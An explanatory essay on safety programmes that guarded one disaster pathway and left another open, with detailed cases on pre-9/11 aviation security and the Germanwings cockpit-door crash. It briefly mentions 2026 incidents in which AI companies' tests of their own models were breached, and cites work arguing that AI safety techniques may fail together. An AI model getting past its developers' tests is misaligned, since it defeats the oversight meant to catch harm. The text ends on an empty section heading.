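# Safety programmes that left a pathway to disaster open: historical cases and what they suggest for AI safety

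## What it means for a safety programme to leave a pathway open

A safety programme is an organised effort by a company, regulator or government to prevent a particular kind of disaster, such as a hijacking, a reactor meltdown or a refinery explosion. It usually consists of equipment, rules, inspections and training. Its budget is limited and most disasters can happen in more than one way, so the people who run it have to decide how much to spend on preventing each. Sometimes they spend most of the budget on one and do that well, but the disaster then happens in another way that somebody had already described in writing.

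Six cases of this kind are United States aviation security before 11 September 2001, the reinforced cockpit doors that airlines fitted afterwards, the nuclear accidents at Fukushima Daiichi and Three Mile Island, the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, and the 2026 incidents in which AI companies' tests of their own models went wrong. They are relevant to AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, because it also has to divide limited money and people among many possible failures. Comparing such different cases requires a few common terms and some arithmetic.

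### Basic terms

A pathway is a chain of events that leads from a hazard to a disaster. A house fire, for example, can start when oil in a pan forgotten on the stove ignites and sets the curtains alight. It can also start with a worn cable behind the refrigerator. A family that worries only about cooking won't check the cable.

A barrier is any device, rule or procedure meant to interrupt a pathway, such as a smoke alarm or a family rule that nobody leaves the kitchen while oil is heating. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) includes both physical and non-physical means, provided they were planned to prevent, control or mitigate an accident. A rainstorm that happens to put out a fire is therefore not a barrier. Each barrier works only on certain pathways. The smoke alarm helps with fires that start in a pan or a cable, but the kitchen rule does nothing about cable fires.

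The design basis is the set of events, with their sizes, that engineers officially build a plant or system to withstand. For a bookshelf, it might be a load of 30 kilograms. The term comes mostly from nuclear engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary defines a *Design-basis accident* as a postulated accident that a plant must survive with its essential safety systems intact, and its *Design-basis phenomena* include earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods. Under the US Department of Energy's *Design Basis* entry, engineers may take the numbers from generally accepted practice or derive them by analysing the effects of a postulated accident. Either way, somebody chooses a number. An inspector may then check that the shelf holds 30 kilograms without ever asking how many books the owner has.

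The counterpart for deliberate attacks is a threat model, the set of assumptions a security programme makes about who will attack, how and why. A household that buys a strong front-door lock assumes that a burglar will be a stranger. The lock will not stop a lodger who has a key.

A safety portfolio is all the research, rules and protective work aimed at a risk, viewed in terms of how money and people are divided among pathways. For the house fire, it is what the family spends in a year on alarm batteries, an electrician's visit and a fire blanket, including the items on which it spends nothing. A neglected pathway is one that people knew about, or could have known about, and that received little protection compared with others.

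### The arithmetic of several pathways

Suppose that the owners of a holiday cottage worry about burglary. In this invented example, a burglar has a 10% chance of getting in through the front door in a given year and a 5% chance of getting in through the back window. The cottage gets through the year safely only if neither happens. If the two pathways are independent, meaning that a break-in by one makes a break-in by the other neither more nor less likely, the chance of a safe year is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The total risk is the remainder, 14.5%. For any number of independent pathways with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the formula is

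total risk = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)...

The owners can now try out different purchases.

| What the owners do | Front door | Back window | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Fit a much stronger door | 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| Strengthen the door again | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Fit the stronger door, then a window lock | 1% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Fit the stronger door, and burglars turn to the window | 1% | 12% | 12.9% |

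The stronger door is well worth buying, since it removes more than half of the total risk. After that, most of the remaining risk comes from the window. Halving the door's risk again would reduce the total by about half a percentage point, whereas halving the window's risk would reduce it by about two and a half. Even a perfect door would leave the cottage with a 5% risk. Owners who measured their progress by the strength of the door could report improvements every year while the chance of a burglary hardly changed.

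A budget should not always be split evenly across pathways. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, derived the best way to divide a fixed sum among several independent risks, assuming that each unit of money always buys the same reduction in a given risk. For each risk, they divide the current chance of surviving it by how much one unit of money adds to that chance. Money goes first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Once that ratio has risen to match the next lowest, the money is divided between the two risks so that their ratios rise together. If a pound buys the same reduction at the cottage's door as at its window, all the money should go to the door until the door's risk is down to 5%, and then be split equally between the two.

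Elga and colleagues then tested whether people do this. In their first experiment, 783 participants each played the director of an organisation with $100 million to spend on three risks. On average, they spread the money more evenly than the best solution required, giving too little to the risks that people were least likely to survive. This is close to the opposite of the mistake in the six cases, where the money was heavily concentrated. The two findings do not really conflict, because the participants saw every probability on the screen, while the officials and managers in the historical cases had to estimate the probabilities themselves or did not estimate them at all.

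The multiplication also matters less when risks are small. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed with a commenter that for risks below about 10% the total gain is close to the plain sum of the separate reductions. At the cottage's initial risk levels, taking one percentage point off the door risk lowers the total by 0.95 points, and taking one point off the window risk lowers it by 0.90 points. These gains are nearly the same, so the choice depends on how much the next point costs. The argument for securing the window relies on diminishing returns, because the owners have already made the cheap improvements to the door, while a simple window lock is probably still available for a few pounds. If the window were very expensive to secure, the argument would fail.

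Whether the cottage's two pathways are independent makes little difference to the total risk. It would be 10% if burglaries by the window happened only in years when somebody also broke in by the door, and 15% if the two never happened in the same year. Independence matters far more for several barriers on one pathway. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagined ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail together, the chance of failure is still one in ten. Engineers call an event that disables several supposedly independent barriers a common-cause failure. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm and tentatively concluded that they share many of the conditions in which they might fail, though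 with notable variation. Their comparison was theoretical and did not measure failure rates. Even ten independent locks on the front door would not make a burglary through the window less likely.

### When blocking one pathway makes another more likely

Burglars, unlike storms, can respond to a stronger door by trying the window. Displacement happens when attackers shift to a less protected pathway after a programme blocks another. In the last row of the table, the stronger door raises the window's risk from 5% to 12%, so total risk falls only from 14.5% to 12.9%. The owners gain 1.6 percentage points instead of the more than eight they would gain without displacement, although the door works equally well in both cases. If the window's risk rose to about 13.6%, they would gain nothing.

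Something like this may have happened when American airports installed metal detectors in the early 1970s. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice register that rates methods of crime prevention, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley reviewed five studies and found about six fewer hijackings per unit of time after the tighter screening, but about seven more terrorist attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and assassinations. When they combined hijackings and other attacks, they found no statistically significant effect. Four of the five studies used data that ended in 1988, so the result may not hold for later security measures.

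Displacement is not automatic. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, examined whether the American security measures that followed September 2001 moved attacks from targets inside the country to American targets abroad. They did not find such a shift, and concluded that the measures had a large influence on targets in both places. Anyone who claims displacement in a particular case therefore needs evidence from that case, since the arithmetic shows only how much harm displacement would do if it occurred.

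### Unknowable, accepted and neglected pathways

A disaster through an unprotected pathway does not by itself show that anybody made a mistake. Perhaps nobody could have known about the pathway, or the people in charge knew about it and reasonably decided to leave it open. Or perhaps they knew, or could easily have found out, and did little.

Refrigerator coolants probably come close to the unknowable kind of pathway. According to teaching material from the American Chemical Society, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s as a safe replacement for the toxic and flammable refrigerants of the 1920s. Scientists did not work out how these compounds damage the ozone layer until 1974. From then on the pathway was knowable, and a government would have needed a reason to ignore it.

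Infants on aircraft are an example of an accepted pathway. United States rules let a child under two fly on an adult's lap, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long agreed that a child seat is safer. The FAA declined to require one because parents would have to buy an extra ticket, and some of them would drive instead. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) reports that child seats could have prevented three infant deaths in American airline accidents over 32 years, and none in the last 17 of those years. By the agency's estimate, the requirement would raise the average family's fare by 45% and move 11.3 million family trips to the road over ten years. Those trips would add 6.4 billion vehicle miles and, at 11.3 deaths per billion miles, about 72 deaths. The FAA expected the requirement to save at most one infant in ten to 15 years.

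The weakest part of the calculation is the number of families who would drive, which the FAA assumed rather than measured. For trips of under 500 miles, it put the share at one third. The FAA replied that its conclusion would stand even if its estimates were too high by a factor of five. UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (2003) reports a similar view from paediatricians outside the agency, who calculated that the rule might do more harm than good if only 5 to 10 percent of families switched to cars. An earlier official report, cited in the Federal Register's *Child Restraint Systems* (2005), gave a different estimate of the benefit. It expected the rule to save about five infants in ten years, again with a larger loss of life on the roads.

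The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to make rules, never accepted this reasoning. In 1995 it classified the FAA's answer to its recommendation as "Open-Unacceptable Response". The Oregon television station KTVZ reported that the two agencies still disagreed after a door plug blew out in flight on an Alaska Airlines jet carrying three lap infants. The FAA may be wrong about lap infants, but unlike an agency that neglects a pathway, it named the pathway, estimated the risk, compared it with the harm that protection would do, and published the figures so that others could criticise them.

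Dated documents are therefore the main evidence for telling the three situations apart. A pathway can be called unknowable only if a search of the earlier literature finds no description of it, and that conclusion stays provisional because an old memo may turn up. If a pathway was accepted, there should be a document from before the disaster in which somebody with authority compares the risk with the cost of reducing it. If it was neglected, there should be an earlier warning that the responsible people received or could have obtained, and no such comparison in reply. Budgets, staff hours and inspection records then show how little protection the pathway received. Explanations that officials write after the event are much weaker evidence. So are warnings that people remember only afterwards, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is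 known.

The boundary between accepting a pathway and neglecting it is not always clear. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) similarly sorts extreme surprises into events that nobody knows about, events that others know about but the decision-maker does not, and events that the decision-maker judges too unlikely to happen. These categories describe what people believed, whereas acceptance and neglect also depend on what they did about it. A judgement that an event is too unlikely can therefore belong to either. If engineers tested the judgement against the available evidence and wrote down their reasons, they accepted the pathway, perhaps wrongly. If they simply copied a probability estimate from an older document after new evidence had arrived, neglect is the better word.

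### Three tests for the cases

A case belongs in the comparison only if it meets three tests.

1. The programme gave heavy, documented protection to one pathway. Without this, the case only shows an organisation that spent too little on safety in general.
2. Harm or a serious breach then came by another pathway. A breach here means that the barriers failed in earnest, even if little damage followed.
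3. Somebody had described that other pathway in writing beforehand. The warning need not have predicted the date or the exact sequence of events, but it must be older than the event.

The tests select only failures. They leave out programmes that concentrated on one pathway and came to no harm, and written warnings that never came true, so the cases cannot show how often a neglected pathway leads to disaster.

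The AI incidents of 2026 pass the second test because of the breach, not the damage, which was limited and nothing comparable to a destroyed reactor or a crashed airliner. They can show that companies left a pathway open, but they are much weaker evidence than the older cases about how bad the consequences can be.

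## United States aviation security before 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, nineteen members of the Islamist terrorist group al Qaeda hijacked four American airliners soon after take-off. They flew two of them into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. All nineteen hijackers had gone through ordinary airport security, and more than half of them had set off one of its warnings.

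Since the late 1980s the FAA, which set the security rules, had put most of its new money and attention into stopping bombs. The mistaken assumption that hijackers would take hostages and bargain for their release mainly affected the instructions that pilots and flight attendants received. The attack succeeded because of both the focus on bombs and this assumption. The common summary, that the United States had spent its money preparing for the wrong kind of hijacker, is therefore only partly right.

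The fullest record comes from the 9/11 Commission (2004), a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats. Its investigators collected more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed over 1,200 people.

### Seven layers

The FAA did not run airport security itself. Airlines were responsible for screening passengers and their bags, and usually hired private companies that paid their screeners the minimum wage. Airport authorities controlled access to the aircraft parking areas and supplied police. Intelligence agencies passed on threat information. The system handled about 1.8 million passengers a day.

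The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a staff paper for a hearing in January 2004, lists seven layers of defence:

1. intelligence
2. passenger prescreening, which includes watch lists and computer profiling
3. airport access control
4. checkpoint screening of passengers and their hand luggage
5. screening of checked baggage
6. screening of cargo
7. security on board the aircraft

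The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Report* (2004), partly declassified in January 2005, lists six layers of aviation security, counting baggage and cargo as one. Officials did not expect any layer to be perfect and relied on the next one to catch whatever got through.

The plot did not involve checked baggage or cargo, and the evidence suggests that the hijackers entered through the passenger checkpoints. The relevant parts of the security system were therefore intelligence, prescreening, the checkpoint and on-board security.

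### Why bombs came first

The checkpoints were a defence against hijackers. After two very violent hijackings in 1972, the government and the airlines introduced metal detectors and X-ray machines for all passengers. Hijackings within the United States never returned to their earlier level.

In the 1980s the worst losses came from bombs. The 9/11 Commission's staff listed three bombings: an Air India flight in 1985 (329 dead), a Korean Air flight in 1987 (115) and Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 (270). The Pan Am bomb was inside a radio-cassette player in a suitcase whose owner was not on the plane. A presidential commission followed, and a 1990 law then directed the use of machines to detect explosives in baggage.

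The explosion of TWA flight 800 off New York in July 1996 led to the next push for aviation security. Most people in government suspected a bomb. President Clinton set up a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Al Gore, and its main security recommendations, in February 1997, dealt with explosives. Investigators later traced the explosion to an electrical short circuit in a fuel tank, but by then the government was already funding security equipment. According to *Statement of Jane Garvey* (Garvey, 2003), the testimony of the FAA's administrator from 1997 to 2002, this came to $100 million a year and was the first significant federal funding of its kind. The date for installing explosives detectors at all the planned airports moved forward from 2014 to 2007. The Gore Commission also named shoulder-fired and other surface-to-air missiles as a new danger, but did not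 discuss suicide hijackings.

No published figure shows what the FAA and the airlines spent on preventing hijackings in the same years, so the exact ratio is unknown. The evidence that explosives took priority comes mostly from what officials said and ordered. Garvey told a Senate committee after the attacks that "all of our security recommendations have been geared toward explosives".

Protection against bombs was far from complete, however. Most airports had few or no bomb-detection machines. The main barrier was still positive passenger bag match, in which the airline keeps a suitcase off the aircraft until its owner has boarded. This works against someone who checks in a bomb and doesn't board, as in the Lockerbie bombing, but not against a suicide bomber.

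### The Common Strategy

Crews responded to hijackings under a doctrine called the Common Strategy, which the FAA had developed with the airlines and the FBI. According to *The Four Flights*, another 9/11 Commission staff paper from the January 2004 hearing, the doctrine drew on many earlier hijackings, and an FAA official closely involved with it dated it to the early 1980s. Crews were not to try to overpower the hijackers or negotiate with them. They were to delay, give way where necessary, stay in touch with the authorities and land as soon as possible, after which police or soldiers would take over. Trainers also taught them to discourage passengers from heroics.

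The FAA's advice to crews was sensible for the hijackings on which it was based. The longer those hijackings lasted, the more likely they were to end peacefully. But this held only for hijackers who wanted something a government could give them, such as asylum or the release of prisoners. As one FAA official put it, "suicide wasn't in the game plan". The training material gave crews no guidance on what to do if a hijacking turned violent or how to recognise a hijacker who intended to fly the plane himself.

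The doctrine is also why a stronger cockpit door would probably not have saved the four aircraft. When people proposed reinforced doors in early 2001, the head of the Air Line Pilots Association's security committee replied that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

### The hijackers at the watch lists

The FAA's no-fly list, which named people whom airlines had to refuse, had 12 names on it on 11 September. One was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the attacks, who was wanted for an earlier plot. Three more people could fly only after extra screening. The State Department had a separate list, called TIPOFF, of about 60,000 known and suspected terrorists. Two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, were added to TIPOFF in late August 2001, but nobody passed their names to the FAA.

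The gap existed partly because much of the information behind the names was secret, and the FAA's intelligence chief said that the agencies would have had to clear each name separately. The agencies also feared that foreign airlines would share a list with their governments or with the terrorists. The FAA had an older version of the database, but found it unusable because most entries lacked a birth date or anything else to tell a suspect from an innocent person of the same name. Still, the Gore Commission had asked the FBI and the CIA in 1997 to find a way around the secrecy problem. The FAA's former head of security testified that he first heard of TIPOFF at a 9/11 Commission hearing in January 2004.

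A complete list would have caught two of the nineteen hijackers, both on American Airlines flight 77. Catching them might have unravelled the rest of the plot, though that is a guess.

### Why selection by CAPPS changed nothing

The next barrier worked surprisingly well as a detector. Airlines ran the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), which scored each passenger's risk from booking and check-in details. It also picked some passengers at random, to answer worries about discrimination and to make the system harder to study and beat. Check-in staff added passengers who lacked proper identification or could not answer the security questions. The FAA called anyone chosen in any of these ways a selectee.

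Published accounts disagree about how many hijackers were selectees. The staff paper for the January 2004 hearing gives nine, which newspapers repeated, and the later reports give ten. The difference is Mohamed Atta, the leader of the plot, who began the day with a short flight from Portland, Maine, to Boston. CAPPS selected him at check-in in Portland, apparently at random, but the staff's earlier count covered only the four hijacked flights. The *Notes* to the 9/11 Commission's final report put the total at ten of nineteen, with nine of them on the two American Airlines flights.

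| Flight | Hijackers | Selectees | What selection led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 5 | 4, including Atta at Portland | Two men's bags went through an explosives scanner. The airline held Atta's bags in Portland until he boarded. One man had no checked bag. |
| United 175 | 5 | 0 | Nothing |
| American 77 | 5 | 5 | The airline held two men's bags until they boarded. Three men had no checked bag. |
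| United 93 | 4 | 1 | His bag went through an explosives scanner. |
| All four | 19 | 10 | No extra search of any man or his hand luggage |

CAPPS selected at most 7% of all passengers, but ten of the nineteen hijackers were selected. Atta was selected at random, and check-in staff at Washington's Dulles airport picked out two others. The other seven made up 37% of the hijackers, over five times the usual rate. The Transportation Security Administration, which took over airport screening after the attacks, scored the hijackers again at the Commission's request and found that the airlines had applied the formula correctly.

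Selection affected only checked bags, which airline staff scanned for explosives or held until the passenger had boarded. Four of the ten selected men had no checked bags, and the men carried their weapons in their pockets and hand luggage. (The Commission's final report and Garvey's testimony describe the program as considering only passengers with checked bags. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission staff's list of selectees, but it makes no difference to the outcome.)

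In 1996 an FAA advisory group recommended closer scrutiny of selected passengers' bodies, hand luggage and checked bags. Under the manual prescreening system that began that August, screeners searched these passengers' hand luggage. The FAA dropped these searches when it ordered the airlines to computerise the process in October 1997. One designer of CAPPS, the computerised system, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that policymakers feared screeners would concentrate on selected passengers and neglect everybody else. The staff also listed worries about delays, customer complaints, the cost of explosives detectors and discrimination. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Department of Justice had objected to searches at the gate, and in January 1998 the FAA told United Air Lines that no queues should form at its detection machines and that any rare queue had to be ethnically mixed.

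None of these reasons was foolish, but they rested on the belief that a dangerous passenger was one who might leave a bomb in a suitcase. The national alert level in force that summer set a stronger rule on paper, requiring screeners to search selectees' hand luggage and either pat the passengers down or check them with a hand-held detector. The order that created CAPPS did not mention this rule, and the surveillance videos from Portland and Dulles show no sign of these checks.

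### The checkpoint and the four-inch rule

Every hijacker then walked through a metal detector set to respond to about as much metal as a small handgun contains. Of the three airports the hijacked flights left from, only Dulles had cameras at its checkpoints. Majed Moqed and Nawaf al Hazmi each set off two detectors there. Screeners checked both men with a hand-held detector and let them through without finding out what had caused the alarms. An expert who watched the video for the Commission called the screening "marginal at best". Al Hazmi had an unidentified object clipped to his back pocket. Screeners swabbed his shoulder bag for traces of explosives and found none.

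Better screeners might have made little difference. The airlines' checkpoint guide, which the FAA had approved, permitted knives with blades under four inches (about 10 centimetres), so a screener who found one would most likely have handed it back. Records of the hijackers' purchases and items found at the Pennsylvania crash site suggest that their main weapons were short knives. Only one report from the aircraft, on flight 77, mentioned the box cutters that many people remember. The guide did not allow box cutters in the cabin, but it did not explain how a screener should tell one from a permitted pocket knife.

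In 1993 the FAA considered banning all knives but decided to keep allowing blades shorter than four inches. Small blades were difficult to detect, and more sensitive detectors would have produced many more false alarms and longer queues. Most local laws also allowed people to carry such knives, and the agency did not think them menacing. A year later, an FAA assessment listed short-bladed knives as one of the system's weaknesses, because a hijacker could use one to threaten passengers or crew. FAA inspectors did not test checkpoints with knives, since short knives were not among the approved test items.

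The rules forbade Mace and pepper spray, which callers on at least two of the flights reported. Searching the hijackers who had been selected for extra security measures might have turned up a can of it, or part of a fake bomb. This was perhaps the best chance missed at the airport, although nobody knows which of the men were carrying the spray.

### In the cabin

Once the hijackers had boarded, the FAA's security measures did almost nothing to stop them. The country's 33 armed and trained air marshals worked on international flights. Rules from the 1960s required cockpit doors to be locked, but crews did not always lock them, and the doors were weak enough to force open. The same key opened the cockpit door on every Boeing 757 and 767, and each American Airlines flight attendant carried one. Nobody knows exactly how the hijackers got into the cockpits.

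At first, the hijackers behaved much as crews had been trained to expect. They threatened passengers with knives and, on three flights, with a bomb, and moved people towards the back of the plane. On two flights they announced that the aircraft was returning to the airport. A crew that followed the Common Strategy would have cooperated and waited for the landing. People who phoned from the first two flights reported erratic flying and suspected that the hijackers were at the controls, and one caller on United flight 175 said that the passengers were thinking of storming the cockpit. On United flight 93, the last of the four to crash, passengers learned by phone what had happened to the other aircraft and attacked the hijackers.

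### How the two assumptions combined

The layers were supposed to back each other up, but several depended on the belief that an attacker wanted to live. Bag matching relied on a bomber being unwilling to board the plane, and the limits on CAPPS searches followed from the same idea. The Common Strategy relied on a hijacker wanting to land. Hijackers who were ready to die made all of these measures useless at once. This was a common-cause failure, and another layer built on the same belief would not have helped.

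The knife rule depended on a different judgement, that a short blade was not much of a weapon. That is probably true when the people in the cabin fight back, but a short blade was enough against a crew instructed to cooperate. The checkpoint and the crew doctrine therefore made each other's weaknesses worse. Searching the selectees properly would not have taken away their short knives unless the FAA had also changed the rule, and a crew following the Common Strategy might have given in to a hijacker with no knife.

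The investment in detecting explosives affected the outcome less directly, by determining what happened after CAPPS selected a passenger. CAPPS drew partly on profiles of hijackers, but the FAA used its selections only to look for bombs. The checkpoints already performed badly, and the investment did not weaken them.

### What officials had in writing

The FAA's security office had officially considered suicide hijackings since at least March 1998. In reports from 1998 and 1999, its intelligence analysts discussed whether al Qaeda might hijack a commercial jet and crash it into an American landmark, and judged this "unlikely" and a "last resort". In a presentation to airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001, they raised the possibility again but added that "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction".

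The analysts thought a hijacking was more likely overseas, because a hijacker holding hostages needs a friendly country to land in and may need to refuel on the way. But in security briefings to airports in the spring of 2001, they said that a hijacker who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion would probably prefer a domestic flight. The FAA's planning documents in force on 11 September still did not list suicide hijacking as a threat.

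In 1987 a dismissed airline employee in the United States used his staff credentials to bypass screening, killed his former supervisor in flight and brought down a PSA airliner. Officials responded by tightening control over employee credentials, which addressed how he had boarded but not his willingness to die.

According to the declassified staff report, the FAA's leaders received 105 daily intelligence summaries between 1 April and 10 September 2001. Of these, 52 mentioned al Qaeda or its leader, Osama bin Laden, a number that press reports emphasised in 2005. Most of the 52 concerned threats abroad. Five mentioned hijacking as something al Qaeda was training for or could do. Two mentioned suicide operations, but not in connection with aviation. One described air defences at a summit in Genoa, Italy, meant to stop terrorists who might use an aircraft loaded with explosives. None described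 the 11 September plot. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, nevertheless described all 52 as warnings about the group's desire to attack airlines. An FAA spokeswoman replied that the agency had received no specific information that would have let it design a countermeasure, and the Commission's findings support her on that point.

The FAA's response to the general warnings is harder to defend. Of the security orders it issued between early July and the attacks, one dealt with charter flights to Cuba, another added an Egyptian thought to be insane to the no-fly list, and a third tightened security on flights carrying the novelist Salman Rushdie. None changed the checkpoints. On 17 July the FAA proposed a rule to certify screening companies and improve their training, citing terrorists inside the United States as a reason. Congress had ordered the rule in 1996, but FAA officials said the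 White House budget office had delayed it over costs. It was not yet in force on 11 September.

### The case for the officials

Many of the officials' choices look reasonable on the evidence they had. Bombs killed more people per attack than hijackings did. The three bombings of the 1980s that the Commission's staff listed killed 714 people, while the three deadly hijackings on the same list (in 1985, 1986 and 1996) killed 205. No terrorist had hijacked an American carrier anywhere since 1986. In 1997 an expert on suicide terrorism from the Middle East told an aviation security conference that he did not expect such tactics in aviation. In 1999 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert who had served on the Gore Commission, wrote that civil aviation's share of international terrorist attacks had fallen from over 30% in the early 1970s to under 10%.

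Officials also believed that the defences against hijackers were more advanced than those against bombs, so extra money would do more good if spent on stopping bombs. That reasoning is sound if the defences against hijackers really were strong.

Garvey argued in her defence that aviation security has finite resources, and that anyone can think up more attacks than a government can guard against. She said the FAA had no credible reports that anybody was planning such an attack. She also pointed out that people looking back see a few relevant items together, whereas analysts at the time received them among thousands of others over several years. The staff's figures support this last point. The FAA's intelligence unit received nearly 200 pieces of threat information a day, and at that rate would have received over 30,000 between April and the attacks. Information that might have made the pattern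 clearer never reached the unit, including a July 2001 memo in which an FBI agent in Phoenix worried about Middle Eastern men at American flight schools.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*, some officials and airline executives at the January 2004 hearing blamed the intelligence agencies for playing down the few existing reports. Others said they had never considered a suicide hijacking.

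This defence has several weaknesses. Hijackings killed fewer people per attack than sabotage but were much more common. They made up 87% of attacks on civil aviation between 1972 and 1996, according to a chronology by the RAND Corporation and the University of St Andrews. Between 1996 and 2000, there were 64 hijackings and three acts of sabotage worldwide. The death toll from hijackings was low because the hijackers wanted to survive, so it was a poor guide to what other hijackers might do.

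Airport screening looked strong mainly because nobody was attacking it. Officials took the absence of hijackings as proof that it worked, and one airline's security director summed up the attitude as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". Government auditors had reported serious weaknesses for twenty years, and the FAA had its own covert testers. In April 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found little progress, and a 2001 study for the FAA found that screeners had become significantly worse between 1999 and 2000.

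Finally, the FAA waited for evidence of a specific plot before taking urgent action, although its intelligence officials knew that such evidence is rare in counterterrorism. Nobody had given the agency such evidence by 11 September.

The FAA came close to accepting one part of this pathway, the short knives, because officials considered a ban and had reasons for rejecting it. They do not seem to have reopened the question after describing the knives as a weakness in their own 1994 assessment. Neglect is a fairer word for their handling of suicide hijacking, though they were not careless and a hijacking of this kind had never happened before. The documents record a judgement that it was unlikely, but no comparison of the risk with the cost of cheap precautions, such as searching the hand luggage of people whom CAPPS had already selected.

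### Displacement, before and after

The metal detectors of 1973 also provide the best-studied example of displacement. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It modelled the number of each type of attack based on the recent numbers of all types, and tested whether the pattern changed when a new security measure began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, while assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings, rose.

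The review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley is consistent with this. It found no statistically significant net effect when it counted hijackings and other attacks together. This does not prove that the detectors were useless, because the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with a real net benefit or a real net harm. A count of incidents also gives a hijacking that ends with everybody safe the same weight as a bombing.

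Garvey described a case in which officials could watch attackers adapt to new security measures. In early 1995, police in Manila uncovered a plot to blow up 12 American airliners over the Pacific. For six weeks, the plotters changed their plans as the FAA tightened security on flights in the region. One of them turned back from an air cargo building when he saw the new checks. Officials learned of the next plan from intelligence and adjusted security again, until police broke up the group. Officials could manage the displacement because they had intelligence on the plotters' changing plans.

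The Commission's account does not establish that 11 September was also a case of displacement, in which new explosives detectors pushed al Qaeda towards hijacking. It supports only the point that one planner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, moved from bombs to hijacked aircraft, since he was wanted for the Manila plot before he planned the attacks of 2001. The hijackers studied a system whose weaknesses auditors and journalists had published, took test flights, and chose a plan they expected to work at any airport, whoever was on duty. That pathway was already open, whether or not the FAA had closed another.

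After 2001, attackers went back to explosives and kept changing where they hid them. In December 2001 a passenger on a flight from Paris to Miami tried to light a bomb in his shoe. In 2006 the British police arrested a group that planned to carry liquid explosives onto transatlantic flights in drinks bottles. On Christmas Day 2009 a man tried to set off a bomb in his underwear on a flight to Detroit, and in 2010 bombs hidden in printer cartridges travelled from Yemen as air cargo. Each time governments responded with measures against that hiding place, such as shoe checks, limits on liquids, more body scanners and new cargo rules. All four plots failed to bring down an aircraft. They look like displacement, where attackers switch methods when one is blocked, but they do not show how many would-be attackers gave up, and nobody has carried out a 2001-style hijacking of an American airliner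 since airlines reinforced their cockpit doors.

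## Reinforced cockpit doors and the Germanwings crash of 2015

After the hijackings of 2001, governments required airlines to fit cockpit doors that nobody in the cabin could force open. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner used one of these doors to lock out his captain, then flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

### How the door works

The United States acted first. Its Secretary of Transportation set up a team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants, who agreed that airlines had to strengthen the door at once. The team considered the safety problems a stronger door might cause, but judged them minor compared with the danger of another intrusion. In February 2002 a ministerial conference in Montreal backed the same measure for other countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations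 agency for aviation, then added it to its standards. The cockpit door of a large airliner must now resist small-arms fire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and either pilot must be able to lock and unlock it from their seat.

*Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the report by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, gives this history and describes the lock on the Airbus A320. Someone who wants to enter types a code on a keypad in the cabin, and a buzzer sounds briefly in the cockpit. The pilots can check a camera picture before they unlock the door, which stays locked if they do nothing.

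A second code is for emergencies, such as when the pilots have passed out. It sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody reacts, the door unlocks briefly. But anyone in the cockpit can cancel the request with a switch, which also disables the keypad for several minutes. They can renew the block as often as they like.

| Feature | Threat it answers |
|---|---|
| Armoured door, locked in flight | A hijacker who tries to break or shoot his way in |
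| Buzzer and cameras | An attacker who pretends to be crew, or stands behind them |
| Emergency code | Pilots who have lost consciousness |
| Override switch in the cockpit | A hijacker who has got hold of the emergency code |
| Pressure sensors | A sudden loss of cabin pressure |
| Hatch that opens only from the cockpit | A jammed door |

The emergency code has to let a colleague in when nobody in the cockpit answers, and the override has to keep out a hijacker who knows the code. The designers gave priority to the override, so the person in the cockpit can always keep the door locked. That is the right choice if the danger is in the cabin. According to the BEA, the authorities did not fully consider a threat from inside the cockpit, either when they wrote the rules or when they later refined them to deal with decompression and incapacitated pilots.

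### The crash

The captain left the cockpit half an hour after take-off from Barcelona. About 30 seconds later the co-pilot put the aircraft into a descent. The buzzer sounded once, four minutes after the captain had left. The cockpit voice recorder then picked up four calls on the cabin telephone, repeated knocking, and a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened. In the last two minutes it recorded violent blows on the door, which held. The aircraft hit the mountainside six and a half minutes after the buzzer.

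The BEA attributed the crash to the co-pilot's deliberate act and found that the medical system had relied on pilots to report their own illness. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed the co-pilot with a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but neither he nor his doctors told the airline or the authorities. The BEA mentioned the cockpit door among the causes only to explain why nobody could get in, and all eleven of its recommendations concerned medical matters and support for pilots.

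### The Mozambican crash sixteen months earlier

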